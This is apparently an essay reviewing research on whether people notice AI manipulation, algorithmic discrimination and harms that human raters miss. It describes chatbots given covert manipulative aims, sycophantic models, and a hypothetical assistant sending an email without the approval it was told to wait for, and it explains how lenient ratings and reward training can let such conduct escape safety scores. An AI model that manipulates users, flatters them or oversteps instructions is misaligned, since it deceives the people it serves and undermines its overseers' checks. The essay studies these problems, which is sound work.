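The larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google DeepMind. It separates how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) from how often it succeeds (efficacy). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of bringing them round to a particular view. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other,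 they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. Yet people who talked about policy changed their beliefs and behaviour about equally often in the two conditions. For investments and supplements, the instructions to manipulate helped on some measures and made no difference on others.

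This may be partly because the cues do not measure how covert the influence is. A guilt trip is often obvious to its target. Both versions of Gemini hid a goal from participants, so both manipulated them covertly, and the hidden goal may account for most of their influence. Replies that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. People may see through a guilt trip, or the model may have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting.

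Akbulut and colleagues count a manipulation attempt as harmful even if it fails, because the manipulator tried to bypass a person's reasoning. It seems clearer to call a failed attempt wrong but not harmful. European law is narrower still, banning manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

The other study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), introduces PUPPET, a dataset of conversations in which 1,035 people asked the model GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user depend on it. In others its hidden aim was benign, or it had none. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model.

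Shen and colleagues then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the transcripts. Only one of the resulting scores, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, tracked how far people's beliefs had moved, and it did so weakly (a correlation of 0.14). Belief changes varied so much from person to person that no method could have done very well. The comparison also ignored the direction of the change, so participants counted as influenced even if annoyance with the chatbot had led them to disagree with it.

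Language models did better at predicting each person's final rating, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. In the detailed results, two of the four models overestimated how far people's beliefs moved, predicting average shifts of around 5 or 6 points when the true average was 3.3. According to the abstract, however, models underestimate these shifts.

### Do warnings help people notice or resist?

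Some researchers have built interfaces that warn people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of them had DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tags replies that use a manipulative tactic. Clicking a tagged reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows the name of the tactic and a description of the hidden aim it may serve.

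Participants without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale. Those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 against 5.02). DISARM therefore seems to have helped participants both notice the manipulation and resist it.

Even participants without DISARM noticed some of the bias, rating the advice slightly above the middle of the bias scale. In a pilot with 12 people, an earlier version of the chatbot was often so blatant that participants noticed the manipulation unaided, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment. One pilot participant had sensed "that it was trying to push me" but didn't know how until they saw the tactic named in the tags.

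DISARM takes its tags from the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot records the tactic it is about to use. No real product would have this advantage. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People might have rejected good advice if DISARM had tagged it.

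Participants rarely confronted the chatbot, even when they could see the tags. They questioned its motives or told it to stop manipulating them in 4.6% of their messages, and carried on without resistance in 40.5%.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, got a different result with an animated dog that barks when a chatbot uses a dark pattern, a design trick that steers users against their interests. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script containing ten such tricks. Participants without the dog went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those whose dog barked and showed a warning they could dismiss. When the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its rival, half of the participants without the dog chose it, but only 13% of those who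 got the dismissible warnings did.

Other versions of the dog were less successful, and none significantly reduced compliance. Some participants read about the tricks beforehand, and others had to write a reply to each warning before continuing.

The dog did not make people better at recognising the tricks. Participants could flag any message they thought contained one, but 80% of them flagged none of the ten. Those who got the dismissible warnings also did not rate the tricks as more present afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The flags are weak evidence for this, because someone whose dog has just barked at a message has little reason to flag it as well. The ratings are more convincing, although each group had only 30 people.

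The dog also barked about four times per person at messages with no scripted trick, so some of the resistance may have been general wariness.

Two of the researchers read a sample of the messages with definitions of the tricks, but without knowing where the script had placed them, and each found 88%. Participants who had also read definitions beforehand flagged only about 10%. They were busy planning a holiday, and people who are busy with a task seem to overlook what is obvious to someone who is only looking for it.

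Participants were most likely to flag messages in which the chatbot claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread, but they flagged even these only 14% of the time. They flagged flattery 4% of the time and went along with the suggestion that followed it 77% of the time.

| Warning | Noticing, without and with it | Influence, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and an initial warning, from Salvi and colleagues | Reported bias: 22.3% and 39.9% | Chose a sponsored book: 61.2% and 55.5% |
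| DISARM, from Smith and colleagues | Rated bias out of 7: 4.30 and 5.55 | Moved towards the hidden aim: 15.3 and 3.3 points |
| Dismissible barking dog, from Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Flagged tricks: 3.7% and 4.3% | Went along with the chatbot: 71.7% and 53.7% |

The results may differ partly because one warning explained more than the other. The labels identified the sponsored books but did not explain what the chatbot was doing with its descriptions, whereas DISARM pointed to the exact phrase. The stakes may matter at least as much. A sponsored book was probably as good as any other, so a reader who noticed the label could sensibly choose it anyway, whereas choosing the worse hotel was a real mistake. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had spotted that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted product. Some of them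 may have wanted it, so their choices were not necessarily failures to resist.

### Would people notice if a human did it?

None of these experiments measured how often people notice the same manipulation when it comes from a person, so they can't show that people miss it because it comes from a machine. The search engine in the book experiment is a useful baseline, but it doesn't replace a comparison with a human salesperson.

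A few studies have compared how well chatbots and humans persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people who were paid to persuade. But an AI may be more persuasive because it has more facts to hand, so these results don't show that its attempts to persuade are harder to notice.

People overlook commercial influence even without a chatbot. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that many users struggle to tell adverts from other search results. In the search version of their own study, hardly anyone identified the sponsored books.

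There is still some reason to think a machine could make the problem worse. A customer who knows that a salesperson earns commission will probably discount their praise, but a chatbot may seem to have nothing to gain. Observers who struggle to imagine a machine with a bad motive would then have less reason to look for one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more went along with the chatbot more often and reported less awareness of its tricks. But they measured trust after the conversations, so noticing the tricks may instead have lowered people's trust.

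A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show two groups the same sales conversation, tell one that a chatbot wrote the recommendations and the other that a salesperson did, and ask both whether they noticed any bias. They could then reveal the hidden aim and ask how wrong it was, which would separate people who never noticed the manipulation from people who excuse it. Smith and colleagues asked participants how morally wrong the chatbot's hidden aim was but did not report the answers.

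## When does discrimination or exclusion by an algorithm go unprotested?

Discrimination by an algorithm is most likely to go unprotested when nobody can see it. A rejected job applicant knows only their own result, and a woman who never sees a job advert doesn't know the job existed. When people learn that an algorithm has discriminated, most object, though usually with less anger than if a person had done it. They may also be slower to see bias in an unequal outcome when an algorithm produced it, but some experiments have found the reverse.

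Exclusion means denying people an opportunity or service, or giving them a worse one than others get, often without their knowledge. The shoppers whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books had at least read its arguments, but a person whom an algorithm screens out may have only a rejection email to examine.

### Anger at a known bias

Amazon once developed a program to screen CVs that penalised phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and says it never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies based on similar cases, with nearly 4,000 participants.

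In most of the studies, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had rated the applications, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Both groups were told outright that the screener had consistently given women lower scores than men.

| Measure | Algorithm | Human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the screener discriminated (0 to 100) | 80.2 | 89.1 | 0.41 |
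| Prejudice seen in the screener (0 to 100) | 59.4 | 74.7 | 0.58 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 73.4 | 0.42 |
| Outrage among Norwegian technology workers (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 6.60 | 0.34 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 66.6 | 0.61 |

Few participants excused the algorithm, since their average agreement that it had discriminated was 80 out of 100. But they were about 12 points less angry about it.

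Bigman and colleagues attribute the gap in outrage to perceived prejudice. People who saw more prejudice in the screener were more outraged, and once the researchers held perceived prejudice constant, it no longer mattered whether the screener was a human or an algorithm. Because that was only a correlation, they varied prejudice directly in a later study by telling some participants who had programmed the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.85 out of 7 for the human and 5.52 for an algorithm with no stated maker. Telling participants that the programmers came from a company known for treating women badly closed the gap, with outrage at 5.83. Outrage was 4.96 when the programmers came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally.

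This is good evidence that motive matters, although participants may have disliked the sexist company and let that affect their answers. It also suggests that a company with a good record on equality would face less anger over the same biased product, even though the women the product marked down would be no better off.

Another of the studies, in which participants read that an algorithm was either "just like a human being", with its own tastes, or a tool that computes, fits less well. Those who read the first description saw the algorithm as more prejudiced (60 out of 100, compared with 46) but were no more outraged (about 52 in both groups). Bigman and colleagues suggest that human likeness also made people more forgiving, which cancelled out the effect of the perceived prejudice. Hu and Joo, however, both found that people responded more strongly to an AI's misconduct when it was humanised.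 Given these mixed results, making an algorithm seem human is not a reliable way to provoke protest.

The size of the outrage gap is uncertain too. In two of the studies, the gap was not statistically significant in the first batch of participants, so the researchers recruited more until it was. They registered the extra recruitment in advance and reported it openly, but adding people after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely. Five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination all found a gap, so the effect is probably real. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. I would trust the smallest figure most, because it came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

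### Technology workers and companies

Bigman and colleagues surveyed staff at five Norwegian companies that supply technology to banks, and 155 passed the attention check. Participants imagined that their employer had given either a program or a man called Mr. Davie full power over hiring engineers, and that the program or Mr. Davie had penalised women. They were less outraged when the program discriminated than when Mr. Davie did. This gap was widest among those who said they knew a lot about AI, and it disappeared among those who said they knew relatively little.

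Knowing more about AI may make it harder to imagine that a program dislikes women. But the workers rated their own knowledge, and their outrage was close to the top of the scale in both cases. They were about equally worried by the two cases, and their lower outrage did not noticeably reduce their support for an apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women.

The company may gain less from blaming its algorithm than the abstract implies. According to the abstract, people are less likely to hold the organisation responsible when an algorithm discriminates. But in the study that measured outrage at the company, participants were angrier at a company that screened applications with an algorithm than at one that used a person, even before they learned of any discrimination (23.6 against 11.4 out of 100). After they learned of it, anger rose less at the company with the algorithm, and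 the two levels no longer differed significantly (64.5 against 60.2).

When other participants compared two such companies side by side, they did judge the one that used the algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54.4 against 59.7. They also gave it less credit when its screening led it to hire more women. People seem to give an algorithm less praise as well as less blame.

The result on legal liability is larger but easier to justify. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that the rejected women were suing under an American law against intentional discrimination and had to show intentional prejudice. The men found the company less liable when an algorithm had done the screening. They were arguably right under that instruction, because a biased algorithm is weaker evidence of prejudice than a biased employee. Bigman and colleagues also say they don't regard the lower outrage as irrational. The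 result is a problem mainly if victims have to prove intent to get any remedy.

### Seeing an unequal result but no bias

Discrimination by an algorithm can go unprotested when people don't recognise it as discrimination, whereas even mild outrage can lead someone to sign a petition. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when an algorithm had made the decisions.

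Bonezzi and Ostinelli argue that people see less bias in an algorithm's decisions than in a human's because they expect an algorithm to ignore who someone is and apply the same rules to everybody. People who assume the process was even-handed conclude that a gap in outcomes must reflect a real difference between the groups. The researchers found that people who reasoned this way became more likely to endorse the stereotypes behind discrimination and less willing to act against it. Members of the stigmatised groups also saw less bias in the algorithm.

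Bigman and colleagues tested something similar by asking participants whether men are statistically better than women at maths. Agreement was about 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a person had marked the women down. This apparent contradiction may arise because those participants already knew that the ratings were discriminatory, so they didn't need a stereotype to explain the gap. If so, stating clearly that a system discriminated may prevent the more damaging error of believing the stereotype, even if people remain less angry than they would be at a person.

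The belief that algorithms treat everyone alike is harder to correct because it is partly true. An algorithm can apply one rule to everybody and still put a group at a disadvantage. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) gives the example of American postcodes, which can stand in for race when a lender estimates credit risk. Rosa's scheduler also used one formula for the whole warehouse, but the formula counted complaints, and she was the one who had complained.

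Explaining where algorithms get their biases does not seem to change people's opinions of them much. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, asked 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Participants found it largely unfair and said they would not trust it. Telling them that such algorithms learn from past human decisions and repeat the biases in them had little or no effect on their opinions, perhaps because most of them already considered the algorithm unfair.

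Experiments disagree on whether people see less bias in algorithms than in humans. In *Artificial fairness?*, people judged a police decision to be about equally unbiased whether an algorithm or a human made it. They saw less bias when the decision turned out well. Observers who judge fairness by results will probably miss discrimination that doesn't visibly harm the organisation, such as turning away good applicants when there are plenty of others.

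According to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, users may also fail to recognise a biased score as an error, partly because hiring software often summarises each candidate in a way that encourages a superficial look. To catch the bias, users have to go back to the applications and check whether similarly qualified people got similar scores, but the software is meant to save them that work.

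### When people judge the algorithm more harshly

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the opposite pattern with loans. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, half of them women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions and others that a statistical model had, but the predictions were identical. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

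Eight of the ten had repaid, and the assessor had wrongly judged four of those eight uncreditworthy. In the unbiased version, two of the four were men and two were women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the assessor misjudged every creditworthy woman and none of the creditworthy men.

Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until they saw the first mistake. They then rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also found it less accurate and harder to understand, although they had the same information about both, and they were less willing to let their own bank use it.

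Mok and colleagues add that a biased mistake widened the gap. After the first error, fairness ratings fell significantly further for the model than for the analyst in the biased version, but not in the unbiased one. It is doubtful that participants were reacting to bias, because one case can't reveal a pattern. At that point, people in the biased version had seen one creditworthy woman turned down, and so had many people in the unbiased version.

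The written comments, though few, are more useful here. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. One participant noticed that the model never predicted that a woman would repay. Two participants who had watched the analyst make the same predictions described the analyst as fair.

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) also seems at first to show that people are quick to see bias in algorithms. It reports experiments in which people judged whether bias had affected a set of ratings. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes nine of these experiments, with more than 6,000 participants in total. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb properties whose hosts had distinctively Black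 or white names. They then read that a host's race can influence such ratings, and judged how likely it was that race had influenced a set of ratings they were shown.

The researchers sometimes showed participants their own ratings and said they were an algorithm's. People saw more bias in their own ratings, and were more likely to correct them, when they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings.

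But participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in an algorithm's. They saw less bias in their own, an effect psychologists call the bias blind spot. People check themselves for bias by asking whether they were thinking about race, and conclude that they were not, but they judge everybody else by results. So the experiments show that people are lenient towards themselves, not that they treat an algorithm more harshly than another person.

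| Source | What participants saw | Comparison | Result for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | A statement that the screener had marked women down | A human screener | Less outrage |
| Bonezzi and Ostinelli | A gender or racial disparity | Human decisions | Less bias seen |
| Mok and colleagues | Ten predictions, each followed by the true outcome | A human analyst | Less fair |
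| *People see more of their biases in algorithms* | Ratings that a named bias might have influenced | The participant's own ratings, and other people's | More bias than in one's own, as much as in other people's |

The findings of Mok and colleagues conflict with those of the first two papers, probably in part because the studies asked different questions. Outrage depends heavily on motive, whereas a fairness rating can also reflect how well a system does its job. Bigman and colleagues asked about both in one of their studies. After reading about the discrimination, participants found the hiring process about equally unfair with an algorithm (17.9 out of 100) and with a person (20.3), even though they saw less prejudice in the algorithm.

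Proof of error may also affect whether people protest. Without it, they can attribute an unequal outcome to a real difference between the groups. Mok's participants could not do this for the rejected women, because they had just read that these women repaid their loans. They judged the model by its mistakes, much as Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judge machines by outcomes. Such proof is rare outside experiments, since a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Everyday conditions are therefore closer to those in which people see too little bias.

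### Do the people who lose out object more?

Most of these experiments asked bystanders. The group that an algorithm disadvantages has more reason to object, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In their large British sample, Bigman and colleagues found that men were clearly less outraged by sex discrimination when an algorithm committed it, while the difference among women was smaller and only borderline significant. But they had not planned this analysis, and Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that stigmatised groups also see less bias in algorithms than in humans.

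According to *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer when it came from an AI than from a human, and accepted it more readily. That could spare someone's feelings after an ordinary rejection, but it would make someone who had been discriminated against less likely to question the decision.

Reminding people of human prejudice can make some of them more accepting of a biased algorithm. Lima and colleagues told some participants about the history of racial injustice in hiring. White participants became more critical of the biased algorithm, but participants from racial minorities came to see it as fairer and trusted it more, even though it discriminated against Black applicants. Lima and colleagues suggest that thinking about biased humans makes the algorithm look objective by comparison. This reaction is not necessarily a mistake, because a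 flawed program could be a better option for someone who expects a prejudiced manager.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found that the reason for the discrimination affects whether its targets object. They told 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes in letting new doctors into its buildings. When the system had discriminated against Black doctors because its training data did not represent them properly, participants' willingness to recommend the hospital averaged 3.24 out of 7. When they had no explanation for the discrimination, the average was 4.04, no lower than when the system had favoured Black doctors (3.76). Participants seem to have held the discrimination against the hospital only when they knew of a human failing behind it. But the experiment did not include a biased human guard, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven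 one.

Some people object to an algorithm's decision but say nothing. In research described by Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When fairness feels different*, men were more likely than women to voice concerns about algorithmic decisions that seemed unjust, even though all the participants knew they could safely speak up. If a hiring system marks women down, complaints will therefore understate the problem.

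### What one rejected applicant can't see

In the cases so far, everyone knew at least that there was a decision and what the overall result was, but real applicants rarely know this much. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a large company, and the two groups are equally qualified. A screening program selects 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews.

| | Applied | Interviewed | Rejected | Success rate |
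|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Women | 500 | 60 | 440 | 12% |

Anyone who sees the table can tell that something is wrong. If the program treated men and women alike, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Each of the 440 rejected women sees only her own email, which is the same as the one that 400 men received. Even if somebody showed her the table, she couldn't tell whether the program had wronged her personally. At the men's success rate, 100 women would have got an interview, so the bias denied interviews to 40 women, about one in eleven of those rejected. The others would have been rejected anyway.

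Asking other applicants would hardly help a rejected woman find out whether the process was fair. Suppose she compares results with four other women and five men. In about half of such comparisons, counting her own rejection, the men will have done no better than the women. If she sees this result and concludes that the process was fair, she is reasoning sensibly from the evidence she has.

The arithmetic would be the same if a human had screened the applications, so observers can miss this kind of bias in human decisions too. Morewedge says in Boston University's account that bias is hard to prove in a single hiring decision but that adding up many decisions can reveal it. Bigman and colleagues note that a single administrator might discriminate against hundreds of applicants, whereas an algorithm could discriminate against thousands. Larger numbers also make the gap easier to detect, provided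 that someone records the applicants' sex and compares the outcomes.

Users can sometimes detect bias themselves. Lima and colleagues mention that Twitter users worked together to discover that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They could do this because anyone could upload a picture and see how the site cropped it. A woman applying for a job can't easily resubmit her application as a man, although researchers can run a similar test with paired applications.

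### Adverts that some people never see

Advertising can exclude people before they apply for anything. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes skewed ad delivery, in which a platform shows an advert disproportionately to some groups even though the advertiser wanted a balanced audience. It names three main causes: the platform's predictions of who will find the advert relevant, competition between advertisers for the same people, and differences in how often groups engage with adverts.

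Discrimination can be hard to recognise when it results from competition between advertisers. *Into the Unknown* cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker on adverts for jobs in science and technology, which were meant to be gender-neutral. More advertisers were competing to reach women, which made showing them adverts more expensive. A system designed to get the most out of a fixed budget therefore showed the adverts to more men. This can happen without anyone holding a view about women in science, so an observer who looks for a prejudiced person may not find one.

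Skewed delivery of adverts is not always unjust. *Into the Unknown* mentions bodybuilding adverts on Facebook that went to an audience more than 80% male, and few women will feel wronged by that. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) counts a skew as discriminatory when it works against a disadvantaged group and the advert offers an economic opportunity, such as a job, where equal access matters. It measures skew on a scale where 1 means none and any lower value means that delivery disfavours the group.

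Platforms also have a commercial reason not to correct the skew. If one group responds to an advert less often, showing it equally to everyone will make it perform worse, even if the platform predicts each person's response perfectly. *Into the Unknown* reports this argument from earlier work.

A woman who does not see the advert gets no rejection email and has no result to compare with anyone else's. Her male colleague sees an ordinary job advert. The advertiser could notice the skew by checking a breakdown of its audience by sex, but it may be satisfied with the applications it received and have no reason to check.

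### Worse treatment from language models

Language models can exclude people in ways that are just as hard to see in a single conversation. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had given models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes, though no one had mentioned race. When asked directly about Black people, the same models made fairly positive statements, so a rater who checked only for openly racist remarks would have passed them.

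Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that some chatbots answered factual questions less accurately when the user appeared to have little education or weak English. These users can't see the better answer that someone else would have received, and they may be less able than most to spot the mistake.

People who write without AI may also be at a disadvantage. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models choosing between two descriptions of a product or a research paper tended to prefer the one written by a language model, and did so more strongly than human judges. If employers use such models to read applications, a candidate could lose out for writing their own covering letter, and most people would not suspect this.

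The models in these experiments are now old, so the exact results may not hold for current ones. But the method of detection would be the same, because in each case the researchers had to compare two versions.

People who work with a biased algorithm may not notice its effect on them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the biased algorithm had increased their bias about as much as the accurate one had improved their accuracy. A recruiter who reviews an algorithm's shortlist could likewise adopt its bias and still believe their judgement was independent.

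### Feeling left out by a machine

People can feel hurt when a machine excludes them, even if they don't think it has done anything wrong. Psychologists study this with Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to one another and, after a few throws, the others stop throwing it to the participant. In 2004, Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson told some participants that the other players were people and others that the computer controlled them. Excluded participants reported a weaker sense of belonging and control, and lower self-esteem, than included ones. Exclusion hurt about as much when they believed they were playing with the computer as when they believed they were playing with people.

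Observers in the outrage experiments considered the screener's motive and judged an algorithm less harshly because it had none. The Cyberball players had no such motive to resent either, but they still felt rejected. An investigator who asks only whether the machine did something wrong could therefore miss a harm that asking how the person felt would reveal.

Cyberball and the hiring studies are only partly comparable. Being left out of a ball game is trivial, and Cyberball measures momentary distress, whereas the hiring studies measure moral judgement. A Cyberball player also sees every throw go to somebody else, while the woman who never saw the job advert lost far more but couldn't feel left out when it happened.

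## What do human ratings of AI behaviour leave out?

Ratings leave out any harm that the rater doesn't see, and they don't show whether the rater would have judged a person differently. A harm can even raise a system's ratings, because people tend to like a chatbot that flatters them and rate it highly.

Developers use ratings to measure how well an AI system behaves and to train it. A mistaken rating can therefore hide a harm and make the next version of the system more likely to cause it.

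### From one judgement to a score or a reward

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to draft an email to a client and wait for approval before sending it. The assistant sends it without waiting. The email is good and the client is pleased. A paid rater then reads the transcript and has to judge whether the assistant did anything wrong.

A developer might calculate a safety score by asking several raters to judge each transcript and reporting the share in which most of them saw misbehaviour.

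To train an AI, developers often have raters compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard method, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The other 40 raters make the difference smaller, but training still pushes the AI towards flattery, even with users who would have preferred the frank answer.

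Companies usually combine several signals to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria for rewarding ChatGPT's answers, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

All four ways of missing a harm can affect the rating of the email. One rater skims past the instruction to wait and does not notice the act. Another excuses it because the email was good. A third reclassifies it by ticking "did not follow instructions", which is listed on the form as a quality problem. A fourth thinks the company is responsible, so they do not blame the assistant and answer "no" when asked whether it did wrong.

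If raters treat a harmful act as a quality problem, it doesn't count towards the safety score, but this does less harm to training because a low quality mark also discourages the behaviour. If they miss the act or excuse it, both the safety score and the training suffer. For example, when an assistant sends a good email without getting approval, the email gets a high mark and the assistant becomes more likely to skip approval next time.

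### What a majority vote does to leniency

In Maninger and Shank's second study, 39.1% of answers about subversion excused a machine and 18.1% excused a person. If a developer shows each transcript to three raters who respond as those participants did, and records the majority view, the chance that the majority excuses the act is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the chance that one rater excuses it.

| Rule for excusing an act | Machine's act excused | Person's act excused |
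|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 39.1% | 18.1% |
| Majority of three | 33.9% | 8.6% |
| Majority of five | 30.2% | 4.4% |
| All three must agree to excuse it | 6.0% | 0.6% |

A single rater is about twice as likely to excuse a machine as a person. With a majority vote among three raters, the machine is about four times as likely to be excused, because voting removes more than half of the excuses for a person but only a few of those for a machine.

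Maninger and Shank warned that artificial agents may undermine authority without a social backlash if people don't see this as immoral. In a rating system, such agents would get good safety scores because raters wouldn't object to what they did.

The calculation assumes that raters judge independently, that each is equally likely to excuse the act, and that paid raters reading transcripts would respond like online participants reading one-line scenes about rudeness. It also assumes that every transcript is equally easy to excuse, which is the most doubtful assumption. When a human resources coordinator banned bright colours at work, 57.4% of participants saw nothing wrong. A majority of three raters would excuse that act 61% of the time, and adding more raters would push the figure higher, because voting strengthens the majority view even when it is mistaken.

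The raters' independence is also doubtful, because people who work from the same instructions may make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, three raters would be no more accurate than one.

Flagging a transcript whenever any rater objects would catch far more misconduct, as the last row of the table shows. But it would also raise more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, three raters together will flag about 14%.

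### Lenient raters or confused ones?

Raters might excuse machines more often because they want stronger grounds before they call a machine's act wrong, or because they are worse at telling a machine's wrongful acts from its harmless ones. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It requires both a hit rate (the share of wrongful acts that raters flag) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless acts that they flag).

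A rater's discernment, written *d′*, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The rater's threshold is how much worse an act must look than the average harmless act before they flag it.

The hit rates below come from Maninger and Shank's figures for subversion, on the assumption that all the acts really were wrong. The false-alarm rates are invented, because the study had no harmless scenes.

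| Case | Wrongful acts flagged | Harmless acts flagged (invented) | Discernment (*d′*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 81.9% | 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Machine, with a stricter threshold | 60.9% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Machine, with poorer discernment | 60.9% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A developer who knows only that raters flagged 60.9% of the machine's wrongful acts can't tell whether the raters applied too strict a threshold or couldn't distinguish wrongful acts from harmless ones. If the threshold is too strict, telling raters to flag anything doubtful should fix it. Confused raters given the same instruction would also flag more harmless acts, so they need better information about what the machine did.

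In He and colleagues' experiment, students judged an AI less harshly than a person for wrongful acts but not for neutral ones. This looks more like poorer discernment than a change in the threshold for calling an act wrong. But the neutral acts, such as wearing a heavy coat in summer, were too obviously harmless to reveal a small change in that threshold. A better control would be an act that resembles a wrong but is acceptable, such as an assistant sending an email without asking because its user gave it permission last week.

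### A harm that raters enjoy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason. It is hard to detect with human ratings because the rater is often the person being flattered.

Raters may also disagree about what to look for. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, including agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. Two raters told only to "flag sycophancy" could reasonably flag different transcripts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) deals with this by rating agreement and flattery separately.

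Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's replies about half a point higher. Training on those quality ratings would favour the endorsing chatbot, even though it left people less willing to repair the relationship.

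Some of these people may have been right not to apologise, since nobody checked who was at fault in the real conflicts. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap in quality ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of disapproval.

In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people a written reply about an imaginary conflict, telling some that an AI had written it and others that a person had. The wording was the same in both cases. People rated flattering replies higher for quality than disapproving ones, and the flattering replies influenced them about equally whichever author was named. They rated a reply 0.64 points lower for quality, and 1.09 points lower for moral trust, when they thought an AI had written it.

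So there is no sign here that people judge flattery more leniently because it comes from a machine. They would probably miss it in a friend's advice too. The main difference is that the models flatter more, endorsing users' actions 49% more often than humans did across all the questions in the study.

### Why users miss flattery

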